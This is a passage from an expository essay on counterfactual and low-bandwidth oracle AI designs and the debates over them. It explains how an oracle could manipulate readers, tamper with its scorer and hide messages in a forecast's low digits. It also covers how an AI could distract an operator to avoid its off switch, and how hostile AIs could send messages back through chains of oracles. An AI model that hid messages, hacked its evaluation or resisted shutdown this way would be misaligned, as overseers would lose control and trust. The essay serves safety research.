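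It also gives some idea of how many episodes training would take. If each episode concerns one company drawn at random, it takes about 100 erased episodes for all 26 to come up at least once. With an erasure probability of 1%, that means about 10,000 episodes in total, and the network would need several erased episodes per company if the profits were noisy.

### What has to hold

Armstrong and O'Rourke concluded that both of their designs were safe and useful, even for a superintelligent oracle, provided that the tasks are episodic and people take precautions when they use more than one oracle. Armstrong's 2016 draft also assumes that people stick to the protocol. Dai thought Armstrong and O'Rourke's conclusion was wrong or misleading because other dangers remain.

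The sharpest objection in the discussion of *Oracle paper* was to the episodic condition. A commenter asked whether Armstrong was assuming that the AI would play nice. He answered that designers choose the oracle's reward function, so in theory they can make one that stops at the end of the episode, and can train the oracle episodically too. His reply is fair if the oracle pursues exactly the reward its designers wrote down. But the objection still applies if training produces a system that pursues something slightly different, such as its total reward over many episodes, because a message that earns no reward in one episode could increase its reward in later ones.

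Another condition is that, after an erasure, nobody reads a second answer from the oracle before the first episode ends. Otherwise the outcome no longer comes from a world without the oracle's advice. People may break this condition, because Alice still wants to know the answer and will be tempted to ask again. One commenter proposed having the oracle assume that all its future answers would be erased too, so that Alice could ask as often as she liked. Armstrong pointed out that *n* erasures in a row have a probability of ε to the power *n*. With ε at 1% and five questions, that is one chance in ten billion, and the oracle would base every answer on what Alice does in that world, where she would be very frustrated. He preferred to forbid repeat questions and make erasures rarer.

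Rarer erasures mean fewer lost answers, and in the ideal design the incentives stay the same however small ε becomes. In a slightly faulty design they don't. Suppose there is a small chance δ that a release during a read episode still pays the maximum reward of 1, perhaps because someone left the episode open by mistake. Suppose also that an honest answer scores 0.5 more than the release message when erased. The message is then the better choice for the oracle whenever

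(1 − ε) × δ > ε × 0.5

With ε at 1%, the design can tolerate a fault about once in 200 read episodes, but with ε at 0.01%, it can tolerate only one in 20,000. Armstrong's claim that the design is robust to slight imperfections therefore holds only if faults are rare compared with erasures. A smaller ε means users lose fewer answers, but it also reduces the safety margin.

### A short list of answers instead

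The low-bandwidth oracle picks its answer from a short list, and people read the answer and act on it before the oracle receives its score. If the list is short enough, it probably doesn't include the message that would lead to release. In the funding example, the oracle names a team, the funder backs that team and another chosen at random, and the oracle earns its reward if people judge after a year that its team did better. This gives feedback every time, while the counterfactual version almost never does, but the judges may know which team the oracle recommended. A longer answer can be split between oracles. For a ten-bit answer, one oracle could supply the first five bits and another the last five, so that each chooses among 32 options instead of 1,024. Armstrong and O'Rourke advise this only when people can check the first half before asking for the second, since otherwise each oracle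 could supply half of a dangerous message.

Armstrong later compared the two designs in a small simulation. The oracle outputs a number between −5 and 5, and the outcome depends on the number people see. The self-fulfilling answers are −2 and 4. He also added an output near 2.5 that hacks the setup and gets a perfect score.

An oracle limited to the 11 whole numbers settled on −2 in 50.3% of 1,000 runs and on −3 in the rest. Both answers had an expected squared error of 1. When Armstrong let the oracle choose in steps of 0.1, for 101 options in total, it found the cheat and used it from then on. The shorter list protected the oracle's users only because the cheat happened not to be a whole number.

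The counterfactual oracle's answer had a one-in-ten chance of being erased, in which case people saw a 0 instead. The oracle could have output any number, including the cheat, but it chose 1, the average outcome when people see 0. The cheat didn't help in erased episodes, because it works only on people who see it. When people see the answer 1, the average outcome rises to 2 and the expected squared error is 2, twice that of the oracle with 11 options.

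### Doing without a reward

Christiano asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward, or whether a plain sequence predictor, a program that estimates the next observation in a series, would be enough. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, agreed that a sequence predictor would be enough.

The program receives a history *h* of past observations and its own past predictions. Whenever an erasure happens, a special message *e* goes into the history too. The program's task is always to give the best prediction of the next observation as if *e* had just arrived, whether or not it has. If no information leaks, then for any two predictions *p* and *p*′ and any next observation *x*,

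P(*x* | *h*, *e*, *p*) = P(*x* | *h*, *e*, *p*′)

This is the same independence as before, but the program doesn't have to compare rewards or choose an answer for its effects. It also meets Muehlhauser's objection to pure predictors, because the question itself assumes that nobody reads the answer. Armstrong stresses that the result is much easier to interpret. A self-fulfilling prediction could be almost anything unless one understands the world very well, whereas this prediction is what would have happened if nobody had seen it, and "there are no loops in the definition".

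In this version, erasure is random for a different reason. The program always answers as if *e* had arrived, so it doesn't need to be uncertain about whether its answer will be erased. But it learns what follows *e* from past erasures, so those have to be typical. If operators erased forecasts only in quiet weeks, when they could spare them, the program would learn to associate erasure with calm markets and would forecast calm in the middle of a crisis.

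Armstrong adds that a program with a causal model of the world doesn't need the message, because it can work out what would follow from an erasure and predict that. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) contains a similar design, in which erasures happen only in the "planning world", the model that the system uses to work out its answer. Users then never lose an answer, but there are no real erased episodes to show whether the model is right about what happens when nobody reads the forecast.

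The same method can apply to systems that act. In Armstrong's proposal, designers who want to rule out certain routes of influence, such as an AI affecting whether someone presses its off switch, choose a harmless default action. The AI then evaluates every option as if the switch were as likely to be pressed as under the default. Suppose that chance is 10%, and the AI scores 1 if nobody presses the switch and 0 if someone does. Distracting the operator would cut the chance to 1% but reduce the score by 2%. An ordinary maximiser expects 0.9 from doing nothing and 0.99 × 0.98, about 0.97, from distracting the operator, so it distracts the operator. Under Armstrong's rule, the distraction scores only 0.9 × 0.98, about 0.88, so the AI leaves the operator alone. The oracle is the special case in which the forbidden route is people reading the answer.

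Armstrong also proposed comparing the counterfactual prediction with the ordinary one, which doesn't assume an erasure. The gap between them would show how manipulative a forecast could be. In the bank example, the two predictions could be 5% and 98%, which would be a good reason not to publish. But the gap doesn't measure the effect of publishing the counterfactual forecast. For the company with a baseline of 6, the two predictions are 6 and 10.5, a gap of 4.5, although publishing the 6 raises the profit by only 1.8. A large gap can also be benign, as with a flood warning that gets people to move their cars. Finding the gap also requires calculating the ordinary prediction, which means running the kind of oracle that the design was supposed to replace.

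## 2019: What training must do for the incentive to disappear

Armstrong's derivations assume an oracle that already maximises the reward its designers wrote down. Machine-learning developers can't give a system this aim directly. They adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its answers, until the answers score well, and hope that the model then behaves as if it had the aim. In 2019 several researchers discussed whether training would produce the oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke had described.

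### The design as a training procedure

Dai, who had equated counterfactual oracles with Christiano's counterfactual oversight, restated the design as an ordinary machine learning procedure. In his version, an erasure just means the current episode has become a training episode. He listed three features, one of which includes a fourth.

The first is supervised training, in which the learner receives the correct answer, called the label, and a simple formula measures how far its own answer was from the label. This distance is the loss. A reinforcement learner receives only a score, so training rewards any trick that raises it. Dai thought supervised training was safer because a distance formula leaves little room for such tricks.

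Supervised training has this advantage only if the labels don't depend on the oracle's answers. Developers usually take that for granted, since misclassifying a photograph of a dog doesn't change what the photograph shows. But a forecast is made before its label exists and could influence it. Dai's recipe therefore keeps the answer in a protected system until it is time to compute the loss. People may still see the question and may even write the label, like the manager who chose a refund without seeing the system's proposal.

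Online learning means that training continues for as long as the oracle is in use. If a government starts to insure bank deposits, a model that stopped learning the year before will keep forecasting bank runs at the old rate. An online learner will eventually adjust, but Dai warned that before then it might perform very badly, "possibly in a malign way". Adjustment could take a long time, because an oracle that answers one question a day with an erasure probability of 1% gets fewer than four labels a year on average.

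The last feature is that developers select training episodes at random, after the oracle has answered. As in Christiano's scheme, the labeled cases then have the same distribution as the cases people read. If developers instead trained the oracle only on questions that resolve within a week, its forecasts for the following year would never be compared with a label.

The restatement also exposes an ambiguity in the original design. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula, a read episode gives a reward of zero, but in their experiment the network gets no feedback from it. An ideal reward-maximiser would treat the two alike, but a learner might not. With squared error, rewards in erased episodes are negative, so a reward of zero is above average. A learner that reinforces above-average answers will then strengthen whatever answer it gave in a read episode. These updates cancel out over time because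 every answer gets the same zero, but with an erasure probability of 0.1% there are 999 of them for each informative update.

One critic argued in 2019 that such a learner might never learn anything useful. Skipping the update in read episodes solves this, and supervised training skips it automatically because a read episode has no label. The same critic worried that early in training, while its answers were still more or less random, the learner might stumble on a message that persuades its readers to release it. This is very unlikely for a network trained from scratch, since picking 20 words at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 would produce a particular message once in 10⁸⁰ tries. The estimate doesn't apply to an oracle built on a language model, which can write fluent and persuasive text before its first erased episode.

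### The path that erasure cuts

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), Everitt, Ortega and colleagues developed a way to identify a system's incentives from a diagram. A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem as nodes connected by arrows. One node is the agent's decision, another is its reward, and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow from one fact to another means the first influences the second, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent knows that fact when it chooses.

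They say that an agent has an intervention incentive on a fact *X* if it could get a higher expected reward by controlling *X* as well as its own decision. They prove that a diagram is compatible with such an incentive if and only if a chain of arrows leads from *X* to the reward after deleting any arrows that give the agent useless information. "Compatible" means that some choice of probabilities would create the incentive. The absence of a chain therefore rules the incentive out, but its presence shows only that the incentive is possible.

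An incentive in this sense doesn't mean that the agent can do anything about it. A weather forecaster paid for accuracy would benefit from controlling the rain, but no arrow leads from the forecast to the rain. To steer events, an oracle needs a complete path

answer → world state → reward

When people read an answer before it is scored, the answer can influence its score through what they do. Counterfactual oracle training prevents this by hiding the answer from people in scored episodes and giving no score in the others.

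| | Does the answer affect the world? | Does the world affect the reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Yes | Yes |
| Counterfactual oracle, read episode | Yes | No |
| Counterfactual oracle, erased episode | No | Yes |

In an erased episode, the oracle still has an incentive to make the outcome easier to predict, because its score would be higher, but it has no way to do so. It could influence the outcome in a read episode, but this would not improve its score. Everitt and colleagues write that whenever the system has an incentive to influence the world, "it lacks the ability".

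The result depends on treating the two kinds of episode separately. A single diagram covering both, with the coin flip included, would have an arrow from the answer to the world, because people sometimes read the answer, and another from the world to the reward, because the scorer sometimes uses what happens in the world. The theorem would then indicate an incentive, even though no single episode contains the whole path. This type of diagram shows that one thing can influence another, but not that it does so only when the coin lands heads.

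*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) avoids the problem by drawing two copies of the world. The answer affects the actual world, but the reward depends on a counterfactual world in which nobody reads it. No arrow leads from the actual world to the reward, so the incentive to influence the actual world disappears. The paper also describes supervised learning with independent labels as another way to break the path. Once deployed, such a system keeps acting as if its answers didn't affect the labels, whether or not they do.

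These diagrams assume an agent that already understands its situation and pursues the reward shown. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues call that reward "a kind of fiction" once a system has finished learning, because its parameters are frozen and nobody rewards it any more. They still expect it to predict the system's behaviour. But a diagram contains only the arrows people drew, so it does not show an unexpected influence of the answer on the scoring software, or an interest the model picked up in training.

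### Indifference in read episodes

The oracle gets zero reward whenever its answer is read, whatever the answer says, so it has no incentive either to manipulate its readers or to avoid manipulating them. An honest forecast and a message that starts a bank run both score zero. The oracle is honest with its readers only because it must choose its answer before it can know whether the answer will be read, and honesty is rewarded if the answer is erased.

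Suppose the oracle notices some clue *c* about whether an erasure will happen. Its expected reward for an answer *o* becomes

P(erased | *c*) × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | erased, *c*]

If the clue lowers the chance of erasure from 1% to one in a million, the honest answer still has the highest expected score. But if the chance falls to zero, every answer has the same expected score, and the design no longer determines what the oracle says. It might give an honest forecast or the worst message it can produce.

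Unlike an ideal maximiser, a trained model might keep giving honest answers out of habit, because training produced them in similar cases. But if the model can tell that its answer will be read, training never corrects what it does in those episodes, so its good behaviour there depends entirely on how well the habit carries over.

An oracle may be able to tell from a question that nobody will score the answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the oracle to questions that an automatic system could score after an erasure. For instance, asking whether a medical treatment will work elicits useful information only if people test the treatment whenever the answer is erased. If a hospital would never pay for the trial, an oracle that can work this out expects a score of zero whether or not its answer is erased, so it has no incentive to be right. The same would happen if someone asked it to draft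 a speech, because no simple formula compares a speech with a correct one. Users must therefore be ready to score the answer to any question they ask, even if they rarely have to.

### How small a side interest is enough

In the last section's calculations, ε never changed which answer was best, because it multiplied every term in the oracle's objective. It can change the best answer if the objective gives even slight weight to something the oracle can achieve only when people read its answer.

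Let δ be the weight it gives to influencing readers. (In the last section, δ was the chance of a faulty episode.) If *G*(*o*) is the influence that answer *o* would have on readers, on a scale from 0 to 1, the oracle chooses *o* to maximise

ε × E[*S*(*F*, *o*) | erased] + (1 − ε) × δ × *G*(*o*)

Suppose a distorted answer would lower the score by 0.1 but raise influence from 0 to 1. With an erasure probability of 0.1%, the expected loss is 0.0001. The expected gain is 0.999 × δ, where δ is the weight on influence, so distortion is worthwhile once δ is just over 0.0001.

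Smaller distortions are cheaper still. With squared error, shifting a forecast by *d* from the honest figure costs only *d*², so a shift of one percentage point costs 0.0001 in an erased episode. If influence grows in proportion to *d*, the best shift is never zero for any positive δ. When a shift of *d* gains *d* units of influence, the best shift is

*d* = (1 − ε) × δ / 2ε

| Erasure probability (ε) | Weight δ at which a distortion costing 0.1 of score pays | Best shift in a forecast if δ is 0.0001 |
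|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.011 | 0.05 percentage points |
| 1% | 0.001 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 0.1% | 0.0001 | 5 percentage points |
| 0.01% | 0.00001 | 50 percentage points |

Shifting a forecast by only five points can be enough to cause a bank run. Suppose the chance of a run is 45% if nobody reads the forecast, and that depositors panic if the published forecast is 50%, as before. Publishing 50% instead of 45% adds 0.0025 to the expected squared error in an erased episode, or 0.0000025 after multiplying by an ε of 0.1%. If causing the run counts as one unit of influence, a weight on influence of about one in 400,000 is enough for the oracle to publish 50%.

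Multiplying the reward in each erased episode by 1,000 would make up for this if the oracle then gave its reward 1,000 times as much weight and its other interest the same weight as before. But in neural network training, multiplying the loss by 1,000 mostly makes the training steps bigger. It doesn't necessarily make the network give accuracy 1,000 times as much weight.

The calculation shows how an oracle would act on an interest in influence, but doesn't explain where that interest would come from. One possible source is language models' training text. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that training models to imitate people's writing plausibly leads them to imitate human drives, and that rewarding answers for their effect on raters makes this worse. This gives us reason to expect δ above zero in an oracle built from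 such a model, though nobody knows how to measure δ.

Training on erased episodes works against the distortion, and if the learner skips read episodes, a small ε doesn't weaken each update, which still reflects the full extra loss from a shaded forecast. But that extra loss is small compared with the noise. In the bank example, the difference in loss between forecasts of 45% and 50% averages 0.0025 per episode, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. The average difference reaches twice its standard error after about 1,600 erased episodes. With an ε of 0.1%, that takes 1.6 million episodes in total, all about banks in the same position. An auditor comparing forecasts with outcomes would need as many episodes to be reasonably sure that something was wrong.

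### Would training produce a myopic oracle?

The last item on Dai's list of remaining problems was inner alignment, the problem of getting a trained model to pursue the objective it was trained on. The oracle should minimise its loss in the current episode only, on the assumption that this is a training episode. A model could do well in training while pursuing something simpler, such as low loss over all its episodes. It would then have a reason to use an answer that people read to make later questions easier.

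A commenter called Ofer described a learning procedure that would favour models that use their answers to influence later episodes. After each episode, the procedure leaves the model unchanged if it succeeded and replaces its parameters with random ones if it failed. A model that succeeds 90% of the time lasts about ten episodes, while one that uses its answers to guarantee success in every later episode is never replaced. Although the procedure checks only the current episode, it will eventually find a model of the second kind and keep it, however rare such models are.

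Dai replied that gradient descent, the usual method, instead changes the parameters slightly after each episode, in whatever direction would have reduced that episode's loss. If a model does worse today in a way that makes tomorrow's question easier, today's update discourages that behavior. Tomorrow's update doesn't reinforce it, because that update is calculated with tomorrow's question held fixed and depends only on how the model could have answered it better. Ofer accepted this for gradient descent but thought his argument still applied to evolutionary methods, which keep or discard whole models.

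Evan Hubinger, who also works on AI safety, argued that developers shouldn't be surprised to get a far-sighted model, one that cares about more than the current episode, if their training method rewards success across episodes. Training a population of models and copying the best ones is one such method. But he found it quite plausible that ordinary training could also produce far-sighted models, because they might be simpler or easier to find.

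Dai doubted this. He expected a model to have some parameters that control how far ahead it looks, and gradient descent to keep adjusting them until it looked no further than the current episode. Hubinger answered that reinforcement learning usually teaches a model to value later steps within an episode, and that the model doesn't need to represent where the episode ends. If one episode can affect the next, the model would naturally learn to keep looking ahead past the boundary. Dai replied that a supervised oracle gives only one answer per episode, so it has no later steps to learn to value. Dai's argument seems stronger on this point, but he added that inner alignment could fail in so many ways that researchers should try to solve the general problem instead of ruling out failures one at a time.

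Christiano thought most algorithms in common use were known to converge, at least roughly, to maximising reward within each episode. For any suspicious trait, he suggested asking whether the training algorithm would make models with that trait more likely. Ofer's procedure plainly makes models that help their future episodes more likely, because only those models survive for long. Christiano saw no obvious mechanism by which normal reinforcement learning would do the same, but he conceded that he knew of no mechanical test for such traits.

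Gradient descent can correct far-sightedness only when it produces a worse answer in an erased episode. The oracle can't tell which episodes those are, so if it biases its forecasts to do better in later episodes, it will score worse whenever an erasure occurs. But a far-sighted model that has not yet found an opportunity worth taking gives the same answers as a myopic one, so training doesn't correct its far-sightedness.

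Even strict myopia may not remove every reason to influence the world. Ofer imagined an oracle that cares only about its current loss but isn't sure which of several identical copies it is. It might try to bring about many copies with easy questions or very reliable hardware, so that it would probably turn out to be one of them. Christiano replied that training would penalise this behaviour wherever it appeared in training episodes, which makes it another inner alignment problem.

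Dai raised a related worry about oracles that predict people. If a model can't predict a person exactly, its approximation might amount to a human-like agent with values that no human holds. Such a model could score well on average, because most questions don't reveal the difference.

### Tampering with the scorer

Armstrong and O'Rourke also require that nobody can manipulate the automatic validation system. Dai at first thought this would be easy, since the scorer only has to compute the distance between an answer and a label. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that the scorer is a physical machine that the oracle's output can affect. He argued that just making the scorer hard to hack has the same weakness as confining the AI in a box, because the designers are still running a system "that is looking for ways to hurt you".

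Dai asked whether an oracle could really hack a scorer that stores the answer in memory with minimal processing and then applies a simple formula. He thought the risk must at least be much smaller than when people read the answer before the label exists. This seems right for a forecast that fits into a few bytes. But Armstrong and O'Rourke claimed that one advantage of the counterfactual oracle was that its answers can be of any length. Scoring a long report takes a more complicated program, which gives the oracle more opportunities to exploit a mistake. Erasure makes such an attack harder to notice, since people have agreed not to look at the answer.

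Christiano replied that gradient descent doesn't optimise for hacking the scorer, so the question is what the trained model is trying to do. An oracle that got zero loss by hacking the scorer would escape further correction, but so would a model that interfered with its training in any other way.

Dai then worked out which aims would be safe. A model that tried to minimise the loss reported by the scorer would corrupt the scorer if it could. He first thought it would be enough for the model to minimise the true distance between its answer and the label, but he soon noticed that such a model might escape its box and change the label. He wanted a model that would minimise the true distance as if it had no influence over the label, even if it did.

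| What the model tries to minimise | If it could corrupt the scorer | If it could change the label |
|---|---|---|
| The loss the scorer reports | It would | It would |
| The true distance from the label | It wouldn't | It would |
| The true distance, treating the label as beyond its influence | It wouldn't | It wouldn't |

In every episode where neither opportunity arises, all three models give the same answers, so the loss can't be used to tell them apart. Dai called the third "a rather unnatural kind of agent" and concluded that the inner alignment problem was harder than he had thought. He added a note to his post saying he had changed his mind about the claim that a secure scorer rules out both reward hacking and self-fulfilling forecasts.

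### Models that recognise a test

In 2019, an oracle that could distinguish erased episodes from those in which someone reads its answer could reasonably be treated as a thought experiment. Bengio and colleagues now list models that detect when they are being evaluated and adjust their behaviour among the documented signs of misalignment. They cite a 2025 paper by Abdelnabi and Salem, and a 2026 paper by Fornasiere and colleagues on the possibility that models can also detect training.

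A model can learn to recognise most tests by features that ordinary use lacks. Random erasure gives a counterfactual oracle no such features to detect, because the coin flip that decides whether to erase its answer happens only after it has answered.

The protection weakens if anything about the question is correlated with erasure. Suppose operators usually exempt urgent questions from erasure, so that urgent wording is 100 times as common in read episodes as in erased ones. If the overall erasure probability is 1%, an oracle that notices urgent wording can put the chance of erasure at about 0.01%. An oracle that seeks only accuracy would still answer honestly. For an oracle with a side interest, the weight on that interest needed to make a distortion worthwhile falls by a factor of about 100. Urgent questions are also the ones where users are most likely to act on the answer.

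Training the oracle before deployment creates a further gap. Waiting for erasures is slow, so it makes sense to train first on old questions whose outcomes are already known, then continue with random erasures during deployment. The old questions have independent labels because the oracle's answers cannot change past outcomes. But they are not a random sample of the questions it will meet in deployment, and a model that can work out the date can tell them apart. After a million old questions and 1,000 live ones with an ε of 1%, the oracle will have had about ten training episodes in which it could not know whether people would read its answer.

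## 2019–2020: Hostile messages from the predicted world

Even if training produced the oracle that Dai wanted, one that cares only about its loss in the current episode and never tries to influence the label, its answers could be dangerous. The oracle predicts what happens after an erasure, in a world that contains other people and perhaps other AIs. If the question asks for a text, a faithful oracle reproduces whatever one of them would write, even if the author meant to harm its readers. This objection came out of a contest that Armstrong ran in the summer of 2019.

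### A thousand dollars for good questions

In the *Contest* post, Armstrong set aside $350 for the winning question in each of two categories, counterfactual and low-bandwidth oracles, and another $300 for interesting entries that didn't win. Entrants had to say how long an episode would last and how to calculate the reward by its end. They could run the oracle only once per episode, and anyone who proposed using several oracles had to explain why that would work.

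In one sample entry, Armstrong asked an oracle for Google's share price a month ahead. If the answer was erased, the programmers would not ask this or any other oracle the question for a month. In another, he asked a low-bandwidth oracle which of his friends would surprise him most in the next two weeks. He thought this fairly safe because the choice gave the oracle only about three bits of influence, enough to pick one friend out of eight.

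Dai's entries for the counterfactual oracle mostly tried to obtain human work before anyone had done it. One would ask the oracle for the best posts that would appear over a future period on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical work on AI safety. After an erasure, a machine learning model would compare the oracle's posts with those readers had rated highest. A broader version, "Plagiarize the future", would do the same for newspapers and journals. In another entry, the oracle would predict a debate and a candidate would use the prediction to prepare. This cycle would repeat until the candidate won consistently or an erasure stopped it.

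The low-bandwidth entries asked the oracle to direct people's attention. William_S, a forum user, suggested listing possible criticisms of a plan for building safe AI and having the oracle pick one. People would then spend equal time on that criticism and a random one, and reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. Dai suggested asking where to look for evidence of the most serious crime in progress.

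Armstrong (2020), in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, gave Dai the counterfactual prize and split the low-bandwidth prize between Dai and William_S. Hubinger won $50 for an oracle that predicts how a person would answer with the oracle's help on sub-questions. This design can settle on self-fulfilling answers, and Christiano won $50 for criticising it. A user called cousin_it won $150, the largest share of the remaining money, for finding a flaw. When Armstrong (2019) reminded readers of the deadline in *Under a week left to win $1,000! By questioning Oracle AIs*, Dai had suggested that organisers of such contests reserve some money for comments that point out flaws.

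### A faithful copy of a hostile text

cousin_it's own entry exposed the flaw. A team promises that, after an erasure, it will watch events for a week and then write the most useful message it can to its past self. The oracle predicts that message, which might contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of disasters. But if a hostile AI takes over during that week, the oracle would be predicting a message written by that AI.

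Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof still holds here, but it does not protect against hostile text. The oracle's best answer is the one that matches the world in which its answer is erased, and in that world the text is hostile. Hiding the answer removes the oracle's own incentive to manipulate people, but not anyone else's.

For example, if the chance that such an AI arises were 1% per year, the chance within 30 days would be 1 − 0.99^(30/365), or about 0.08%. Whether readers see its text depends on how the oracle turns many possible texts into one answer.

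| How the oracle chooses its text | Chance that readers get the hostile text |
|---|---|
| It draws one at random from its forecast of what someone would write | About 0.08% |
| It earns 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise | Close to 100%, if the AI would always write the same text |
| It earns more the closer its text is to the real one | Close to zero |

The exact-match rule does so badly because people could write a thousand-word post in so many ways that no single version has any real chance of appearing word for word. If an AI always writes the same thousand words, that version becomes by far the most likely. Under Dai's similarity score, the hostile text would be a poor match in the other 99.92% of cases, so the oracle would avoid it. He warned, though, that the oracle might find an output that exploits the model measuring similarity.

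Asking for something extraordinary raises the risk sharply. Suppose people would write a convincing solution to the whole problem of AI safety in one erased world out of 10,000, while a hostile AI, if it existed, would write something equally convincing half the time. If the team asks what such a solution would say, on the assumption that one appears, the chance that a hostile AI wrote it is about 80%:

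0.00083 × 0.5 / (0.00083 × 0.5 + 0.9992 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.8

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) makes the same argument about language models. If a prompt demands an output that people would be unlikely to produce, it becomes more likely that the output came from another source, so a model would be expected to predict hostile superhuman AIs before any exist.

### Paying in one world to gain in another

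A hostile AI in the erased world will never see the world where people read the oracle's answer. Writing to those readers takes some effort, perhaps only a few paragraphs, and may expose it, with no benefit in its own world. It will do so only if it is willing to accept a loss in one world for a gain in another.

Nesov (2009), in *Counterfactual Mugging*, invented a puzzle about this kind of payment. Omega, an honest being that can predict your decisions, tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks you for $100. On heads, it gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. You learn that the coin came up tails. Paying now just loses $100. Before the toss, however, a policy of paying had an expected value of

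0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

The hostile AI is in the position of someone who has seen the coin land tails. The oracle plays Omega's part, because its prediction carries the AI's choice into the other world. If the erasure probability is 1%, the odds are much better than the even odds in Nesov's problem, since a read episode was 99 times as likely as an erased one. An AI following the policy that looked best before the draw would accept any loss up to 99 times what it gains when people read its message. If the erasure probability is 0.1%, it would accept a loss of up to 999 times that gain.

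According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, a follower of causal decision theory, which considers only what an action causes, should keep the $100. A follower of updateless decision theory should pay, because under that theory the right policy is the one that looked best before the coin landed. Dai pointed out that the attack on counterfactual oracles therefore depends on how the hostile AI would solve Nesov's puzzle.

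A symmetric version makes paying look more sensible. Whichever side comes up, Omega asks for $100 and then hands over $10,000 if you would have paid on the other side. People who always pay end up $9,900 ahead every time, and people who never pay get nothing. But a commenter on Nesov's post imagined No-mega, a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay Omega. Paying is then the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is below about a third. This objection is weaker for oracles, because an AI in the erased world could find records of the oracle, the question and the hidden answer, but no similar evidence of a machine that rewards silence.

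A hostile AI in the predicted world could harm ours by accident, even if it had no interest in other worlds. It might post on a forum to persuade readers in its own world to run some program, and the oracle would copy the post for readers in ours. When a commenter asked Dai about manipulative posts by another AI, he suggested having the oracle predict a private forum inside a safety team instead. That would exclude an AI that only posts in public, but not one that has taken over the team.

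### An AI that pays the oracle

Armstrong's own analysis of the objection described a hostile AI that doesn't need to write the predicted text. Suppose the oracle forecasts a number and its answer is hidden. The AI opens the box and checks whether the forecast contains a message that would help it in the world where the answer is read. If so, it makes the forecast come true or sets the reward to its maximum.

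Now the oracle has a reason to include the message, and the proof fails because it assumes that a hidden answer can't affect the outcome. Here the hidden answer does, because the AI reads it.

For a yes-or-no event with a 30% chance, an honest forecast has an expected squared error of 0.21. If an AI with a 0.08% chance of arising would reduce that error to zero in return for the oracle including its message, including it improves the expected score by about 0.00017. Armstrong suggested that an oracle could hide a message in a forecast's less significant digits. Using the third to sixth decimal places would shift this forecast by less than 0.01 and raise the expected error by less than 0.0001, so the oracle would still gain. Those four digits can distinguish only 10,000 messages, and it is hard to see how any of them would lead someone to build a hostile AI, but a long report could carry far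 more. The oracle needs no unusual decision theory, since the reward it expects is an ordinary consequence of its answer, but the AI has to be willing to give something up for a gain in another world.

### Overlapping forecasts

With a 30-day question, the danger seems to come only from AIs that could arise within 30 days. Oracles whose forecasts overlap in time can remove that limit.

Suppose a team asks oracle A on 1 March for a text to be written on 31 March, and asks oracle B on 10 March for a text to be written on 9 April. Without any oracles, a hostile AI would arise on 5 April, after the date A predicts but before the date B predicts. The AI writes the text that B predicts, so people who read B's answer on 10 March receive a message from an AI that doesn't exist yet. If the message persuades them to build the AI by 31 March, it also writes the text that A predicts, and A's readers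 receive its message on 1 March. More oracles could carry a message back further, and cousin_it thought it might travel back decades.

The effect could be large. A chain of 122 monthly oracles, each with an erasure probability of 1%, would cover ten years. An erasure at any later link would break the chain. If every message that gets through brings about a hostile AI in time for the previous link, the chance that today's 30-day answer contains such a message rises from 0.08% to about 5.6%.

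That is an upper limit and probably far too high. Armstrong noted that each message has to produce a hostile AI before the earlier oracle's forecast ends, because that oracle gains nothing from what happens later. With 30-day forecasts, a text would have to persuade people to build and release a superhuman AI within a month. He also argued that a chain can only hasten a hostile AI that would have arisen anyway, so there is no chain if no such AI is coming. He later doubted this argument, because oracles running at the same time might cooperate to bring about an AI that rewards them all.

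### Going quiet after an erasure

At first, cousin_it concluded that long-answer oracles shouldn't be used at all. The only precaution he could see was to keep forecasts short and never let two overlap, which would require worldwide coordination. It would also make people's safety today depend on whether people in the future resisted using longer forecasts.

The discussion produced a much less demanding rule. Whenever an N-day oracle's answer is erased, its users stop consulting oracles for N days. The oracle always predicts a world in which its answer was erased, and in that world nobody is reading other oracles' messages from further ahead. After an episode in which the answer is read, people can ask as often as they like. The rule extends Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition that nobody asks again before an erased episode ends, and Armstrong's sample question about Google already included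 something similar.

The share of time users go without oracles depends on how often people ask. With an erasure probability of 1% and one 30-day question a day, an erasure comes after about 100 days on average, and 30 days of silence follow. Users therefore go without oracles about 23% of the time. An erasure probability of 0.1% reduces this to about 3%, but rarer erasures have the drawbacks already described.

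Insurance could compensate clients who were waiting for an answer that was erased. At an erasure probability of 1%, a policy that pays $1 million after an erasure would cost about $10,000 per question, before the insurer's profit. One entrant wanted to buy enough cover to let the team defend itself against a hostile AI, or even halt research on advanced AI, in the erased world. But the more the payout changes the erased world, the less the oracle's predictions resemble the world in which people read them. If a team has promised to stop all research after an erasure and asks for next year's best research, it will receive an empty answer because the oracle is predicting a world without that research.

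None of this helps against an AI that arises on its own during the 30 days, and the rule works only if everyone with a relevant oracle follows it. Armstrong considered other protections, including forecasts that look only minutes ahead, an agreed date that no forecast may look past, and a system that shuts the oracle down without reward when a takeover looks imminent. He thought it might be easier to keep an outside AI from seizing this system than to keep an AI from disabling its own off switch.

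Dai thought a ban was too categorical, since using such oracles might still be the best option in some circumstances. That depends on how many texts people request. If the oracle draws each text at random and every hostile text succeeds, asking a 30-day question each month adds about 1% a year to the 1% risk that people already face. Asking every day could raise the added risk to as much as 26% a year. The answers are worth having only if they reduce the risk from hostile AI by more than asking for them adds. *Conditioning Predictive Models* concludes that "we're only safe if we were already going to be safe", which fits the arithmetic, since the added risk grows in proportion to the original one. People who think a hostile AI is likely within the forecast period would therefore benefit most from the oracle's help but have the least reason to trust it.

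### Answers with no room for a message

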